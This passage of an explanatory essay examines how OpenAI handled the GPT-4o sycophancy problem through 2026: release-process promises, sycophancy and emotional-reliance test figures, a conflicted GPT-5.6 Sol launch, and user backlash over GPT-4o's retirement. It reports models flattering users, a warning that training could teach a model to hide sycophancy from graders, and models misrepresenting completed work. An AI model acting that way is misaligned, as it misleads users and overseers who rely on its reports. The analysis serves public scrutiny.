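OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it had promised to change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

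The company also admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, considered proper release notes the most significant of the new precautions.

At first, outsiders could hardly check any of this. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also asked who had approved the April update and what score a model needed for release.

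OpenAI published the first sycophancy figures in August in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, a drop of 64%.

OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, using a random sample of the model's answers to real users. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In April, OpenAI had lacked this kind of measurement, which tracks the unwanted behaviour itself rather than whether people like the answers.

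OpenAI called the live results preliminary and gave only relative changes. If GPT-4o had been sycophantic in 10% of its answers, a 69% reduction would leave about 3%, but the starting rate isn't public. Training against a sycophancy score can also make the behaviour harder for the scoring method to detect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had warned in Goldman's article that developers might teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". If OpenAI used similar scoring in training and testing, its figures could exclude the subtler flattery that remained.

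### The record through 2026

OpenAI's later reports on its default models contain more about users' mental health than about sycophancy. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a deliberately difficult test of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in 50.7% of cases, and an October update raised this to 97.6%. The August version was already much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, which shows that a model can score well on sycophancy and still often fail on emotional reliance.

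OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) both report on emotional reliance, but neither has a section on sycophancy. In an announcement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*, OpenAI lists sycophancy among the improvements but gives no figure. In *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), the Japanese announcement of the August update, it promises useful corrections where merely agreeing would not help. These statements suggest that OpenAI is still working on the problem, but they don't show whether the 2025 reduction lasted.

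Tests also conflicted for the August 2026 release. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad answers about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant change that tripled the share of unacceptable answers. OpenAI saw no increase in unacceptable answers in its live experiments, so it released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

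OpenAI again let the live results decide, but this decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025 because the live experiments looked for the harmful answers themselves, whereas the earlier ones had measured popularity. Such answers are rare, however, so an increase is hard to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, estimates that about 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies in ChatGPT would break OpenAI's rules on mental health. By the usual formula for A/B tests, reliably detecting a rise from 0.02% to 0.03% would take more than 300,000 graded replies in each group. ChatGPT has enough traffic for that, but OpenAI doesn't say how many replies it checked in August.

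The July report also describes a way to estimate how a new model will behave before any user sees it. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and grades the results automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the method predicted about 30% fewer cases of the model misrepresenting what work it had completed. It could also be used to test for sycophancy without relying on users' approval. But because only the last reply is new, it could miss flattery that builds up over a conversation.

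OpenAI has kept some of its other promises at least in part. It publishes release notes for changes in tone as well as ability, and nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). But these were selected partners, not ordinary ChatGPT users who had volunteered. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Zeff reported in The Wall Street Journal. The company's head of safety systems said the model was not always honest about what it had done. The cancellation is the best evidence that behaviour can now block a launch.

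### Users who wanted the warmer model back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that it was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. They may have missed the flattery, but other things had changed too. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it 'warmer and less annoying'* (2025) reports complaints about shorter answers, slower replies and tighter message limits. Someone who had used GPT-4o to plan a novel could reasonably have preferred it for any of these reasons.

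OpenAI responded within days by making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". In a post quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, it said users would notice small touches such as "Good question", and internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It gave no figures, but checking sycophancy separately from warmth was sensible, because experiments by Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not cause the harms that endorsing users did.

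OpenAI also brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that AI companies should give people at least several months to move to a new model, except when there is a risk of catastrophic harm. A transition period would have helped people who had built routines or attachments around GPT-4o, but it would also have kept them on a model that OpenAI considered too sycophantic. The case for a long transition is therefore weaker when a company replaces a model because of a fault in it.

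CIO&Leader's *ChatGPT just replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5* reports that OpenAI promised clear advance notice when it launched GPT-5.1, and that it finally retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite further protests. By then, users could choose among several personalities, including "candid" and "friendly".

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time. An A/B test with 300,000 people would include about 450 such users, too few to have much effect on the average return rate.

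In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". But if people return less often to a less sycophantic model, the return rate alone can't show whether the model is less helpful or only less flattering.
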